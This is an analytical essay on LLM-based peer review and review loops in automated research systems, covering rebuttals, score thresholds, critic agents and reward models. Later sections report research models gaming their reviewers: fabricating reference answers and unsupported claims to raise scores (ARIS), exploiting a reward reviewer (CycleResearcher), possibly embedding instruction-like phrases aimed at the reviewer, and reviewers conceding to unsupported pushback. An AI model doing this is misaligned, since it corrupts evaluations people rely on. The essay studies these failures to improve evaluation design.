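|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| B | 6.5 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| C | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| D | 5.8 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| E | 5.7 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| F | 5.6 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| G | 5.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| H | 4.8 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| I | 4.3 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| J | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| **Quota accepts** | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, D |
| **Threshold accepts** | A, B, C | A, B, C, D, E, F | A, B, C, D, F |

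Before the rebuttal, both rules accept the same papers. If every score rises by 0.5, the quota still accepts those papers, but the threshold also accepts D, E and F, which were just below it.

If only D, F and H have persuasive rebuttals, the ranking changes too. D overtakes C, and C loses its place under the quota although its score hasn't fallen. The average rise over all ten papers is only 0.15 points, and if every paper had gained 0.15, no decision would have changed under either rule. We therefore can't infer much about decisions from the average score shift unless we also know which papers gained. Percentage agreement can also make a change in decisions look small. The quota's decisions before and after the selective rebuttals agree on 80% of papers, although one of the three accepted papers is different.

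A uniform rise probably doesn't explain AgentReview's own result. If reviewers give whole-number scores, the baseline's average gain was too small for most scores to have risen. The papers didn't improve either, because the author agent couldn't revise them. The chair might still have become slightly more favourable to every paper after reading the authors' promises, but nobody has measured this.

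The choice of rule matters more for *When AI reviews science*, where replies without evidence raised most papers' scores by similar amounts. A quota would cancel much of that rise, while a threshold would turn it into extra acceptances. When Li and colleagues adapted AgentReview's procedure for *LLM-REVal*, they replaced the chair's quota with a decision based on average scores, so a general rise in scores could affect their results in a way it couldn't affect AgentReview's.

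How many papers pass a threshold also depends on how harshly the model scores. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus review the same 57 submissions to ICLR 2027. The versions ranked the papers similarly (correlation 0.73), but the share that received an accepting score was 44 percentage points lower with the newer version. When Guo told the models to give accepting scores to roughly the top 30% of papers, the older version accepted 92% of a smaller sample and the newer one accepted 12%. A reviewer that sees one paper at a time can't apply a quota, so someone has to compare the papers afterwards.

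Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, had GPT-4o-mini score 11,513 ICLR 2025 submissions from their abstracts. With a fixed threshold of 6, the model rejected only 0.5% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below 6, and kappa was 0.004. When Huang and Zhou moved the threshold so that the model rejected as many papers as the human scores implied, kappa rose to 0.112 without any change in the ranking. This is still poor agreement, so a well-placed threshold doesn't make up for a weak ranking. Konan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *PaperScorer*, found the opposite error in GPT-5.5, which rejected too many papers by default although its ratings ordered them fairly well.

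Quotas can also force errors, especially in small batches. ICLR had accepted about a third of AgentReview's papers. If a chair recognised exactly those papers but had to accept three or four from each random batch of ten, about 30% of the batches would contain fewer than three of them and about 21% more than four. In about half the batches, the chair would therefore have to accept a paper that ICLR had rejected or reject one that it had accepted. Such errors would be a much smaller share of the decisions if the chair chose about 30 papers from a batch of 100.

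### Removing the scores

The largest change in AgentReview came from removing the reviewers' numerical scores and leaving the chair with only the text. The Jaccard index fell to 0.20, which means that the runs with and without scores shared a third of their accepted papers. Two random selections would share 30%. With about 155 accepted papers, the difference is roughly five papers, which could be due to chance.

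Jin and colleagues suggest that the chair uses scores as a shortcut. This is plausible, since most papers averaged between 5 and 5.25, so a single 6 could make a paper stand out in its batch. But they don't say whether they deleted the scores from the existing reviews or had the agents write new reviews. New reviews would have raised different points, which alone would have changed some decisions.

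Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* that deleting every review score made model decisions only 3 percentage points less likely to follow a majority of vague reviews. They gave eight recent models 118 ICLR papers, each with its rebuttals and four reviews written for the study. Three vague reviews argued against ICLR's actual decision, and one detailed review argued for it. An area chair agent wrote a recommendation, and a second agent made the final decision. With scores included, that decision followed the vague majority 48% of the time, ranging from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3. When the models saw only the paper, they contradicted ICLR's decision 31% of the time, so the reviews and rebuttals account for about 17 percentage points of the 48%.

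The form of the reviews could explain why the two studies differ. In Xie and colleagues' study, each reviewer argued for a verdict, so the chair could recognise it without a score. AgentReview's reviewers list four reasons to accept and four to reject, whatever they think of the paper, so the score may be the only clear sign of which side they favour. AgentReview's chair also had to choose among ten papers, many with nearly identical scores, while Xie and colleagues' chairs judged papers one at a time, most of which had been clear cases for ICLR. AgentReview's chair may therefore depend on the reviewers' verdicts rather than the scores themselves. Replacing each score with a written recommendation would test this.

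Reviewers' verdicts also seem to affect decisions more than the quality of their arguments does. In another experiment, Xie and colleagues kept real three-to-one splits between reviewers and changed only which side wrote the detailed reviews. The decision stayed the same in 691 of 711 cases. The majority usually agreed with ICLR's decision, so the chairs may have been responding to the paper itself. But if chairs mostly count verdicts, a rebuttal that exposes one reviewer's mistake will help little unless that reviewer changes their verdict.

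Instructions can reduce this dependence. *MMReview* (2025) tells its chair to focus on the quality of the comments rather than overall scores. Xie and colleagues told their chairs to decide independently and not merely count votes. This cut how often the chairs followed the vague majority from 48% to 28%, but it also cut how often they agreed with detailed majorities that supported ICLR's decision, from 99% to 91%.

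Human chairs also follow scores closely. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) reports that reviewers' average scores alone predicted ICLR decisions with an AUC of about 0.955. ICLR 2019 accepted all 43 papers with an average score of at least 7.5 and rejected 204 of the 205 with an average of 4 or less. Some of this agreement may arise before the decision, when reviewers adjust their scores during a discussion led by the chair.

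## Using the author's reply to test the criticisms

An author's reply can also test whether a criticism is right. If a reviewer agent complains that a paper lacks a comparison and the author agent quotes the passage that contains it, the system can delete the complaint without asking anyone for a new score. This idea is the basis of DIAGPaper, a system by Zou and colleagues that looks for weaknesses in papers.

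### How many criticisms are unfounded

Such a filter could help because model reviewers raise many points that don't hold up. In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) collected about 23,000 criticisms of 989 ICLR papers, 62% from human reviewers and the rest from GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 graded them and agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. By its grades, 45% of the criticisms rested on wrong or uncertain premises, and another 28% were sound but didn't seriously threaten any main claim. When Claude Opus 5 reviewed 100 of the papers, only 29.3% of its criticisms were both sound and substantial, but they covered 73.8% of the known good ones. A filter suits such a reviewer because it has already raised most of the valuable criticisms.

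Other estimates of the error rate are much lower, partly because they use different definitions of an error. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged 82% to 86% of the AI reviewers' criticisms correct, depending on the model, compared with 92.3% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer and 79.1% for the lowest-rated. Each AI reviewer could make at most five criticisms, so it may have left out its more doubtful ones.

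In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) counted only clearly false criticisms of objective matters such as calculations and citations. These made up less than 10% of most systems' criticisms, but 67% of the leading systems' mathematical objections to machine-learning papers were false.

An author agent should be most useful when the paper itself settles a reviewer's criticism or question. *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) found that, in reviews from AI conferences, 15.2% of the stated weaknesses had a false premise and 26.4% of the questions were already answered in the submitted papers.

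### DIAGPaper step by step

In DIAGPaper, a model first reads the paper and writes a list of questions. Each question becomes the only criterion for one reviewer agent. For a paper about a language model, one agent had to check whether the results included error estimates and whether the improvements were statistically significant.

Each reviewer agent lists the weaknesses it finds under its criterion and gives the category and relevant part of the paper for each. The author agent then contests each weakness separately. It searches the full paper, labels the criticism fully valid, partially valid or invalid, and rates the evidence as substantial, moderate or weak. The reviewer can respond, and the exchange runs for at most three rounds. It ends early if the reviewer can't counter a well-supported reply, or if both agents agree that the criticism is partially valid.

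The system combines validity and evidence into one score and drops weaknesses that score below 0.4. Zou and colleagues don't explain how they convert the labels to numbers. They chose the threshold using real reviews and revisions, treating an author's edits as a rough sign that the author had accepted the criticism.

Finally, DIAGPaper ranks the remaining weaknesses by category (weight 0.5), validity (0.3) and evidence (0.2). A category scores higher if area chairs mention it often in meta-reviews relative to how often reviewers raise it. The user sees only the top of the list.

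Zou and colleagues' main example is a paper about language models for antibodies. Twelve reviewer agents found 36 weaknesses, and the system kept 14. One reviewer objected that the paper didn't try other ways of pre-training its model. The author agent replied that the paper explained its choice and supported it with experiments, and that leaving out some alternatives doesn't make a design poor. The objection scored 0.32, so the system dropped it. Across all papers, the system kept an average of 40.42% of the weaknesses.

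"Valid" here means the paper's text supports the criticism. The author agent doesn't search other publications, so it can't properly check a criticism that someone else published the main idea first.

### The gain from the author agent

Zou and colleagues tested DIAGPaper on the criticisms in ReviewCritique that experts had judged valid. They used F1, scored out of 100, to measure how much the weaknesses it listed overlap in meaning with the human reviewers' criticisms. F1 combines precision, which is high if most of the listed weaknesses resemble a human criticism, and recall, which is high if the list covers most of the human criticisms.

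| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| DIAGPaper | 50.23 |
| With 20 fixed criteria written by experts | 48.63 |
| Without the ranking | 48.46 |
| Without the author agent | 45.19 |
| GPT-4o with a single prompt | 46.24 |

Removing the author agent lowered DIAGPaper's score by about five points, more than removing any other part did. Without it, DIAGPaper scored slightly below a single prompt to GPT-4o, so the specialised reviewers seem to help only if something shortens their list of criticisms.

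However, removing the author agent also removes the validity and evidence labels that the ranking uses, so the test doesn't show that the argument between author and reviewer is what helps. A model that rated each weakness once, without playing the author or debating anyone, might do just as well. Zou and colleagues didn't test this alternative, which would also take less computation.

### What overlap with human reviews can't show

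F1 counts a criticism that no human made as an error, even if it is correct. In Kim and colleagues' study, human reviewers had not made 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms, but the scientists judged 81.8% of these correct, compared with 84.4% of the rest. A filter could therefore raise its F1 by deleting correct criticisms that humans missed, which are arguably the best reason to add a model to a human panel.

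An experiment by Ryu, Cho and colleagues also supports this. They trained a small reviewer model with a reward for making sound, substantial criticisms and for covering the known good ones. When they replaced the reward for soundness and substance with one for matching known criticisms, the share of the model's criticisms that were sound and substantial fell from 47.4% to 22.3%.

F1 also distinguishes poorly between good and bad human criticisms. GPT-4o's F1 was 46.24 against the valid criticisms in ReviewCritique and 41.11 against the invalid ones. Zou and colleagues therefore use an adjusted measure, which divides the overlap with invalid criticisms by the product of precision and recall on valid ones. Lower scores are better, and DIAGPaper has the best, at 14.92 compared with GPT-4o's 18.80. But these figures imply that DIAGPaper's unadjusted overlap with invalid criticisms is about 40,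 almost the same as GPT-4o's. Its advantage comes almost entirely from matching more valid criticisms. If the author agent were removing the kinds of mistakes that human reviewers make, the overlap with invalid criticisms should fall.

The survival rate alone doesn't show whether the filter is too harsh. The most direct test would be to check the deleted criticisms, which Zou and colleagues don't report doing. If 82% of the initial criticisms were correct, as for the weakest AI reviewer in Kim and colleagues' study, even a perfect filter that kept only 40% of the full list would have to delete about half of the correct ones. But DIAGPaper's reviewers probably produce a worse list, since each has to look for problems under a narrow criterion. If only 27% of their criticisms were sound and substantial, the share in *PaperCritic*'s data, the filter could keep all of those and some others.

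Zou and colleagues had three PhD students judge 50 weaknesses that DIAGPaper and four other systems had raised but human reviewers hadn't. The students judged 88.9% of the weaknesses from DIAGPaper valid, compared with 71.4% of those from GPT-4o. But Reviewer2, which has no author agent, also reached 88.9%. With an average of ten weaknesses per system, one different judgement would change a system's result by about ten percentage points.

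Excessive strictness accounted for 71.4% of DIAGPaper's errors. In these cases, the criticism was factually plausible but demanded something unrealistic, such as large-scale experiments or many additional comparisons. This may be a result of the design, because when a reviewer demands a huge experiment, the author agent can confirm that the paper doesn't contain it, which makes the criticism look well supported. A human author would argue that the request is unreasonable. AI reviews seem to have this fault more generally. Respondents to a survey after a trial at the AAAI conference, described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), thought AI reviews were better than human ones at finding technical errors but more likely to overemphasise minor issues.

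### Reviewers who give in

The filter works only if reviewers give up mistaken criticisms more readily than valid ones. Let $v$ be the share of criticisms that are valid at the start, and let $W_m$ and $W_v$ again be the shares of mistaken and valid criticisms that the reviewer withdraws. The share of the remaining criticisms that are valid is then

$$\frac{v(1-W_v)}{v(1-W_v)+(1-v)(1-W_m)}.$$

The invented Reviewer A withdrew 70% of mistaken criticisms and 10% of valid ones, which raised the valid share from 50% to 75%. Reviewer B withdrew 40% of both, so the valid share stayed at 50%. Since Reviewer B's list got much shorter without improving, a cut from 36 weaknesses to 14 isn't evidence that the remaining criticisms are better.

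In DIAGPaper, the author agent also labels the criticisms it contests, so it partly judges its own case. An agent trained to persuade would be especially unsuited to this role. Zou and colleagues could estimate $W_m$ and $W_v$ for DIAGPaper from ReviewCritique's labelled criticisms.

Models have trouble recognising false criticisms even without pressure from an author. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.5 a paper and one review comment at a time and asked how likely the comment was to be factually correct. The model's AUC was 63 to 68 out of 100, depending on the field, where guessing would give 50.

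Song and colleagues' own system splits each comment into explicit premises and checks each premise against the paper. It did about as well at roughly half the cost. In reviews of language-processing papers, 4.8% of comments contained a factual error. Among the 5% of comments that the system rated most suspicious, the error rate was two to three times as high, but at least 85% were still correct. Song and colleagues intend the system to flag comments for a person to check, and they warn that a false alarm could unfairly discredit a reviewer. DIAGPaper deletes criticisms automatically, so its mistakes are harder to notice.

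### Single criticisms and overall scores

Contesting one criticism at a time may still be safer than asking a reviewer for a new overall score. This is an inference, since none of these studies compares the two directly. A single criticism is usually a definite claim about the paper, so the author can refute it by quoting a passage, and a third party can check the quotation. An overall score can't be checked this way, and a reviewer may raise it because the author answered an easy question well, promised improvements or sounded confident, even if the most serious flaw remains.

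Separate exchanges also limit the damage when a reviewer gives in on one criticism, because the others remain and the chair can see which one the reviewer dropped and why. But this protection is weak if the reviewer gives in on most criticisms, since the dropped ones may include every serious objection.

Separating the criticisms can also remove useful context. In Song and colleagues' tests on language-processing reviews, GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning scored 49.3, no better than guessing, when it checked comments one at a time, and 67.8 when it checked all of a review's comments together. A sensible compromise might be to show the reviewer the whole review but require a separate decision and a quotation for each criticism.

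### A critic for code reviews

*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) tested a similar idea on computer code. A main agent writes the code, a reviewer agent looks for bugs, and a critic agent challenges the review. The critic can reject a reported bug or add one that the reviewer missed, whereas DIAGPaper's author agent only contests weaknesses.

The reviewer and critic argue for at most five rounds while the code stays fixed, so the main agent cannot change it before they have agreed on what is wrong. Afterwards, the main agent edits the code and the review starts again, unless the reviewer and critic immediately agreed that there were no bugs.

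Qiu and Gill used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every role. They compared their method with MARS, in which three reviewers work independently and a fourth agent combines their reviews. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and SWE-bench Verified contains real faults in open-source software. Both use hidden tests to determine whether the code works. SWE-PRBench measures how well review comments match those of human reviewers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

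| Benchmark | No review | MARS | Critic, original prompts | Critic, evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (105 problems) | 77% | 82% | 87% | – |
| SWE-PRBench (100 code changes), F1 | – | 0.501 | 0.457 | 0.533 |
| SWE-bench Verified (500 faults) | 71.6% | 72.6% | 75.2% | – |

The two benchmarks with hidden tests provide a kind of evidence missing from DIAGPaper, because their results depend on whether the code works, not on whether a review resembles a human one. The gains are modest. On LiveCodeBench, the method solved about five more problems than MARS. On SWE-bench Verified, it fixed 18 more faults than the same model without review, but used about 4.5 times as many tokens.

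With its original prompts, the method did worse on SWE-PRBench than MARS and even a single reviewer (0.495). In one case, the reviewer approved a code change and the critic pointed out a real bug. The reviewer confidently rejected the objection without citing any code, the critic gave in, and the final review left out the bug. Qiu and Gill call this false consensus. In another case, the critic accepted the reviewer's doubtful points and added a speculative one of its own.

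Qiu and Gill then changed the prompts so that the critic had to say whether it was citing code that contradicted the review or only expressing a doubt. If the critic only expressed a doubt, the reviewer had to cite code that either confirmed the bug or ruled it out. F1 rose from 0.457 to 0.533, the highest of the methods tested. They wrote the rule after studying failures on this benchmark and tested it on the same 100 code changes, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones.

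The critic didn't prevent excessive demands either. In one SWE-bench task, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a certain function separately, which had nothing to do with the reported fault. The critic didn't reject the question, the main agent added code to handle that case, and the result failed the hidden tests. The model without review had solved the task with a smaller change.

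Under a similar evidence rule for peer review, a reviewer agent could withdraw a criticism only by quoting a passage that refutes it. Software would probably have to enforce the rule. In Zubeldia and colleagues' tests on astrophysics papers, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code could download the works that a paper cited but never did. A system that had to retrieve them found 46.7% of the planted citation errors, compared with 26.7% for Claude Code with similar instructions.

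## Review loops inside automated research systems

An automated research system can use a review to judge a paper and to change its next draft or next paper, whereas a simulated conference ends with a decision. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used a model reviewer to judge finished papers, as did its successor, described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026). *CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses a reviewer's scores to train the model that writes the papers. Other systems use the review as a list of things to fix. The system in *ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026) revises a draft over several rounds, while RoundtableReview, from *Discuss More, Comment Less*, uses a panel of reviewer agents to guide a single revision.

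None of these lets the author answer the reviewer during the loop. LLM-REVal, the simulation Li and colleagues built on AgentReview's procedure, includes both a rebuttal and a revision.

| System | Use of the review | Does the author reply? | What can change before the next review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | Judges finished papers | No | Nothing in the paper |
| CycleResearcher | Trains the writing model | No | The writing model |
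| LLM-REVal | Decides acceptance and guides revision | Yes | The text |
| ARIS | Guides revision and ends the loop | No | The text, code and experiments |
| RoundtableReview | Guides one revision | No | The text |

A reply can raise a score without any change to the work, as replies without evidence did in *When AI reviews science*. A loop without replies avoids this because the system has to change the paper, but the system can still add its defence there, for example in a paragraph explaining why a requested comparison is unnecessary. The system's ability to produce new evidence therefore matters at least as much as its ability to reply.

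### A gate for finished papers

The AI Scientist generates an idea for machine-learning research, writes the code, runs the experiments and writes a paper. In 2024, this cost less than $15 per paper. GPT-4o then reviewed each paper five times following NeurIPS's guidelines and combined the reviews in a meta-review. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes this reviewer as the gate that determines whether a result is worth keeping.

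In principle, the system also archives the reviews and uses them when generating new ideas. In the reported experiments, Lu and colleagues generated the ideas without waiting for the reviews, so that they could run more work in parallel. The reviews therefore didn't inform new ideas in these runs, but they saw no drop in the papers' average review score.

The successor uses OpenAI's o4-mini as its reviewer, again with five reviews and a meta-review. Both versions have about the same balanced accuracy as human committees, but they make different mistakes:

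| Reviewer and papers | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it would accept | Accepted papers it would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human committees, NeurIPS 2021 | 0.66 | 17% | 52% |
| GPT-4o, ICLR 2022 | 0.65 | 31% | 39% |
| o4-mini, ICLR 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 45% | 17% |
| o4-mini, ICLR 2025 | 0.66 | 52% | 17% |

When a reviewer is used to filter papers and most of them are weak, accepting too many is a worse mistake than rejecting too many. Suppose a system writes 100 papers, ten of which deserve acceptance. At its 2025 error rates, o4-mini would accept about eight of these ten and 47 of the other 90, so only 15% of the accepted papers would be good. At human reviewers' error rates, about five good papers and 15 others would be accepted, so 24% would be good. These rates come from human-written papers, and the reviewer could be more or less accurate on papers by The AI Scientist.

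One of the 2024 papers proposes generating two-dimensional patterns with two processing branches, but a coding error makes the layer meant to enlarge one branch's input ineffective. The paper also names the wrong hardware and calls an increase in error from 0.090 to 0.093 a "3.3% improvement". GPT-4o gave it a 5 and rejected it, mainly because of missing theory, simple data sets and heavy computing requirements. The review asked for more detail about the faulty layer but didn't identify the error. It also criticised an "autoencoder aggregator", which appears in neither the idea nor the code changes that Lu and colleagues print. The model may have copied this from the sample review in its prompt.

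When a review only decides whether a paper is accepted, rejecting a flawed paper for the wrong reasons does little harm. In a revision loop, the system would have responded to the same review by adding theory and data sets, leaving the coding error in place.

Yamada and colleagues also use the reviewer to measure progress. It gives higher scores to papers written by newer models and to papers produced with more computation. This pattern could come from better research or from a reviewer biased toward newer models' prose. Another survey, *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), similarly notes that an automated reviewer gave the scores when The AI Scientist's papers reportedly crossed an acceptance threshold.

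With the organisers' consent, Yamada and colleagues submitted three of the successor's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, whose human reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it as planned. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, and the team judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference. The result provides little evidence about the automated gate, because people selected the most promising ideas, code and manuscripts at each stage.

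### A reward for the writing model

CycleResearcher's reviewer, CycleReviewer, is a Mistral-Large-2 model that Weng and colleagues trained on reviews of ICLR 2024 papers. It simulates a panel of reviewers in order from harshest to most generous, then averages their scores.

To train the writing model, Weng and colleagues gave it 4,152 reference lists from recent papers and had it write three new papers for each. The highest-scoring paper of the three became the good example, $y_w$, and the lowest-scoring one the bad example, $y_l$. For a reference list $x$, training reduces the loss

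$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)-\lambda\log\pi(y_w\mid x).$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes paper $y$, $|y|$ is the paper's length, and $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The constants $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ set the strength of each part. The loss falls as the good example becomes more probable per token than the bad one. The last term also rewards the model for producing the good example at all, and without it the papers became repetitive and full of errors. The formula doesn't include why CycleReviewer preferred one paper, so if CycleReviewer preferred a confident tone, the model learns to write that way.

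To save time, Weng and colleagues had the model make up its experimental results during training. A paper could therefore score higher for describing a more promising method or more impressive numbers, even though no one had shown that the method worked.

CycleReviewer gave papers by the smallest version of CycleResearcher an average score of 5.36, up from 5.12 before this training. It gave human preprints an average of 5.24 and accepted conference papers 5.69. When the model wrote 100 papers and kept the one with the highest score, the average rose to 7.02. But three human experts gave papers selected this way an average of 4.8. ICLR's reviewers had given the 2024 submissions an average of 5.5 and the accepted papers 6.4. The experts may have used the scale somewhat differently from the conference reviewers, but that is unlikely to explain why CycleReviewer scored the selected papers far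 above accepted ones while people scored them far below.

A reviewer's errors accumulate when a system keeps the best of many papers. Suppose each score is the paper's real quality $q$ plus an unrelated error $e$, and both follow a normal distribution. The expected share of the increase that reflects real quality is then

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{\operatorname{Var}(q)+\operatorname{Var}(e)}.$$

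If the errors vary as much as the quality does, only half of the rise from 5.36 to 7.02 reflects higher quality. The actual share is unknown because the experts didn't grade any unselected papers.

Weng and colleagues checked whether the writing model had just learned to exploit CycleReviewer. They trained a second reviewer on a separate set of reviews, and it gave the papers an average score of 5.29, compared with 5.36 from CycleReviewer. They take this as evidence of genuine research ability. But both reviewers started from Mistral-Large-2 and learned from ICLR 2024 reviews, so they probably share many preferences. The check also seems to cover ordinary papers, whose original average was 5.36, rather than those selected as the best of 100, where exploitation should be greatest.

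### Resubmission until acceptance

LLM-REVal applies similar pressure by letting authors revise and resubmit rejected papers. Li and colleagues took 100 human papers from ICLR and had DeepSeek models write 100 more on the same topics, with predicted instead of real experimental results. DeepSeek-R1 played every role in the review, including the author who wrote the rebuttals, and accepted papers with an average score of at least 6. DeepSeek-V3 revised the rejected papers according to their reviews and resubmitted them, for up to six rounds.

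In the first round, the reviewing system accepted 78% of the model-written papers and 49% of the human ones. The second round covered the 22 remaining model-written papers and 35 human papers whose source files were available. The average score rose from 5.79 to 6.09 for the model-written papers and from 5.66 to 6.02 for the human ones. By the third round, the system had accepted all the original model-written papers. After the sixth round, it still rejected 5% of the human papers.

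The papers improved somewhat. Human annotators examined 230 problems that the reviews had raised in the 22 model-written papers. They set aside 56 that rewording could not have fixed and found improvement in 81 of the other 174 (47%). The first revision therefore left about 65% of all 230 problems unimproved, though some of these may have been mistaken or unimportant. After one more round, the system had accepted all of the papers. The annotators compared individual paragraphs, so their judgements don't show how much better the papers were as a whole.

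Chance could also have raised the scores. Each paper entered the second round because it had scored below 6, and some of those low scores must have been bad luck. Reviewing the same papers again would probably have raised their average even without revisions. Repeated rounds increase the chance that an unrevised paper will reach 6. A paper with a 40% chance of reaching 6 in any one round has a 95% chance ($1-0.6^6$) of doing so at least once in six rounds.

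The wording may also have raised scores. When Li and colleagues had a model polish 40% of the text of human papers without changing the content, the papers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. That is most of the gain they got from a full revision, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote those revisions too. Each new round also included a new rebuttal. Li and colleagues could have measured how much the revisions themselves contributed by resubmitting some papers unchanged and others with only their style polished.

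Human judges disagreed with the reviewing system's higher scores for model-written papers. Li and colleagues chose 15 pairs of papers on the same topic in which the model-written paper outscored the human one by the most. Annotators preferred the human paper in 56.7% of comparisons and the model-written one in 33.3%. Choosing these pairs probably also selected the system's largest errors, so the disagreement over a typical pair may be smaller.

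The human-written papers that never passed had received about 5 out of 10 from ICLR's reviewers, and ICLR 2024 had accepted one of them. Low-scoring human papers disproportionately discussed risks, bias, attacks or limitations, and they scored lower the more negative words their abstracts contained. An automated research system that follows such a reviewer could learn to leave out limitations and unwelcome results.

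### Authors and reviewers built on the same model

Using related models as author and reviewer makes these problems harder to notice. Ding and colleagues describe research by Panickssery and colleagues (2024) in which models gave higher scores to text that they recognised as their own. This preference goes along with low perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of $n$ tokens, perplexity is

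$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i\mid w_1\dots w_{i-1})\right),$$

so a text that the model finds predictable has a low value. A language model tends to write text that it finds predictable. If the same model then reviews this text and favours what it finds predictable, the paper gains points that have nothing to do with the research.

A review loop can increase this initial advantage. If a system keeps, rewards or imitates the papers its reviewer scores highly, it will also learn the reviewer's biases, such as a tendency to favor a familiar structure. Ding and colleagues warn that such a system could even discover phrases that work as instructions to the reviewer, since training reinforces anything that raises the score. Author and reviewer would then agree more and more without the research improving.

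Ding and colleagues consider several remedies. A panel of different models recovers some independence, but less if the models learned from similar data. Calibrating the scores shows how uncertain they are but adds no new information about the paper. The best remedy is a check that the writing model can't influence, such as a software test or a physical measurement. Only nine of the 24 systems they examined fed their results back into new research. Seven of these relied on mechanical checks and one on its authors' own claim. The only one with outside validation was CAMEO, a materials-science system that used physical experiments and predates language-model agents.

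LLM-REVal gives another reason to expect only limited benefit from switching to a different reviewer model. Li and colleagues repeated the reviews with GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5, and all three also favoured the papers DeepSeek had written. Models therefore seem to favour model-written papers in general, in addition to any preference for their own.

### How ARIS separates the roles

ARIS, an open-source system from May 2026, uses one model to do the research and recommends a reviewer model from a different developer. By default, Anthropic's Claude does the research and a model from OpenAI's GPT family reviews it, or the other way round. In each round, the reviewer scores the draft and lists the changes it needs. The research model then revises the draft and can run new experiments. The loop ends when the score passes 6 out of 10 and all critical points are resolved, or after four rounds.

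Yang and colleagues chose two model families so that author and reviewer would share fewer mistakes. This requires a second provider and gives users less control, because their drafts, and sometimes code, go to another company. It also can't remove blind spots that most current models share, a problem Ganesh and colleagues noted in mixed panels of reviewers.

The reviewer also reads the files directly. The working model may tell it only where they are and what the review is for, because a reviewer that started from a summary would be judging the working model's account of the research. How well this works depends on which files the reviewer reads. By default, a manuscript reviewer reads only the manuscript, which can itself misdescribe the experiments. A reviewer with access to the code and results could notice the discrepancy, but the review would take longer and expose more confidential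 material.

To pass, a paper must reach a threshold score and have its critical points resolved, because a well-written paper could score highly despite a fatal flaw. This protection works only if the reviewer judges correctly whether those points are resolved. If it gives in on a critical point, the flaw gets through. The limit of four rounds saves money and gives a paper fewer chances to pass by luck, but it can also stop the work just before an important correction.

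ARIS can run its reviewer with or without memory of earlier rounds. A fresh reviewer hasn't seen the earlier reviews, so its previous opinions and scores can't bias it. But it also can't tell whether the system fixed the earlier problems, and it may ask for new changes each round. A reviewer with memory can check each correction, but it may focus on its old list and miss new errors. Yang and colleagues require a fresh reviewer for the loop that polishes the finished paper and for the final check of its numbers. They use memory only where checking earlier corrections matters more than independence.

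Yang and colleagues expect the working model to mislead the reviewer to raise its score quickly. Users had reported reference answers that a model had made up, scores calculated relative to the model's own predictions, and claims that no result file supported. ARIS therefore adds a three-stage audit. A reviewer first inspects the evaluation code and results. The system then labels each claim as supported, partly supported or invalidated. Finally, a fresh reviewer compares the numbers in the paper with the raw result files. This audit is harder to satisfy with good prose than a general review because it checks whether the files contain the reported numbers, but it only issues warnings and doesn't stop the work.

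Yang and colleagues haven't tested any of these choices against an alternative. They propose comparing a model that criticises itself, two agents running on the same model, and two different models, using at least 12 drafts and equal computing budgets. So far they report one overnight run, in which the score rose from 5.0 to 7.5 over four rounds and about eight hours. During the run, the system did more than 20 experiments and deleted claims that the evidence didn't support. The experiments and deleted claims are better signs of progress than the score, since the score came from the reviewer the system was trying to satisfy. Yang and colleagues warn that a loop can overfit to its reviewer's preferences, and that too many rounds can make a paper worse.

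ARIS can write rebuttals, but only in a separate procedure for answering outside reviewers after submission. Its internal reviewer receives the revised work but never a formal reply from the author.

### Revision guided by a panel

RoundtableReview, from October 2026, is meant to improve the criticisms before the author acts on them. It uses six reviewer agents with different roles, all running on the model GLM-5.2. Three represent academic research and three represent industry, including a technical expert and a "strategic leader". Each writes at most three comments without seeing the others' work.

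The agents then judge each other's comments. Each must disagree with at least three of them and may agree with at most five. This quota makes it harder for the panel to herd towards easy agreement, but it also forces an agent to object when every comment is sound. The system deletes a comment if at least three of the other five agents disagree with it. The agent that wrote a surviving comment can keep, revise or withdraw it, and the panel votes on what remains. A comment passes if

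$$\sum_j \alpha_j\,\beta_j\,v_j > 0,$$

where $v_j$ is +1 or −1 for each of the other five agents, $\alpha_j$ is the weight of the agent's role, and $\beta_j$ reflects how relevant that role is to reviewing papers. A chair agent turns the comments that pass into three to six recommendations. The writing system revises the paper once, without replying to the panel.

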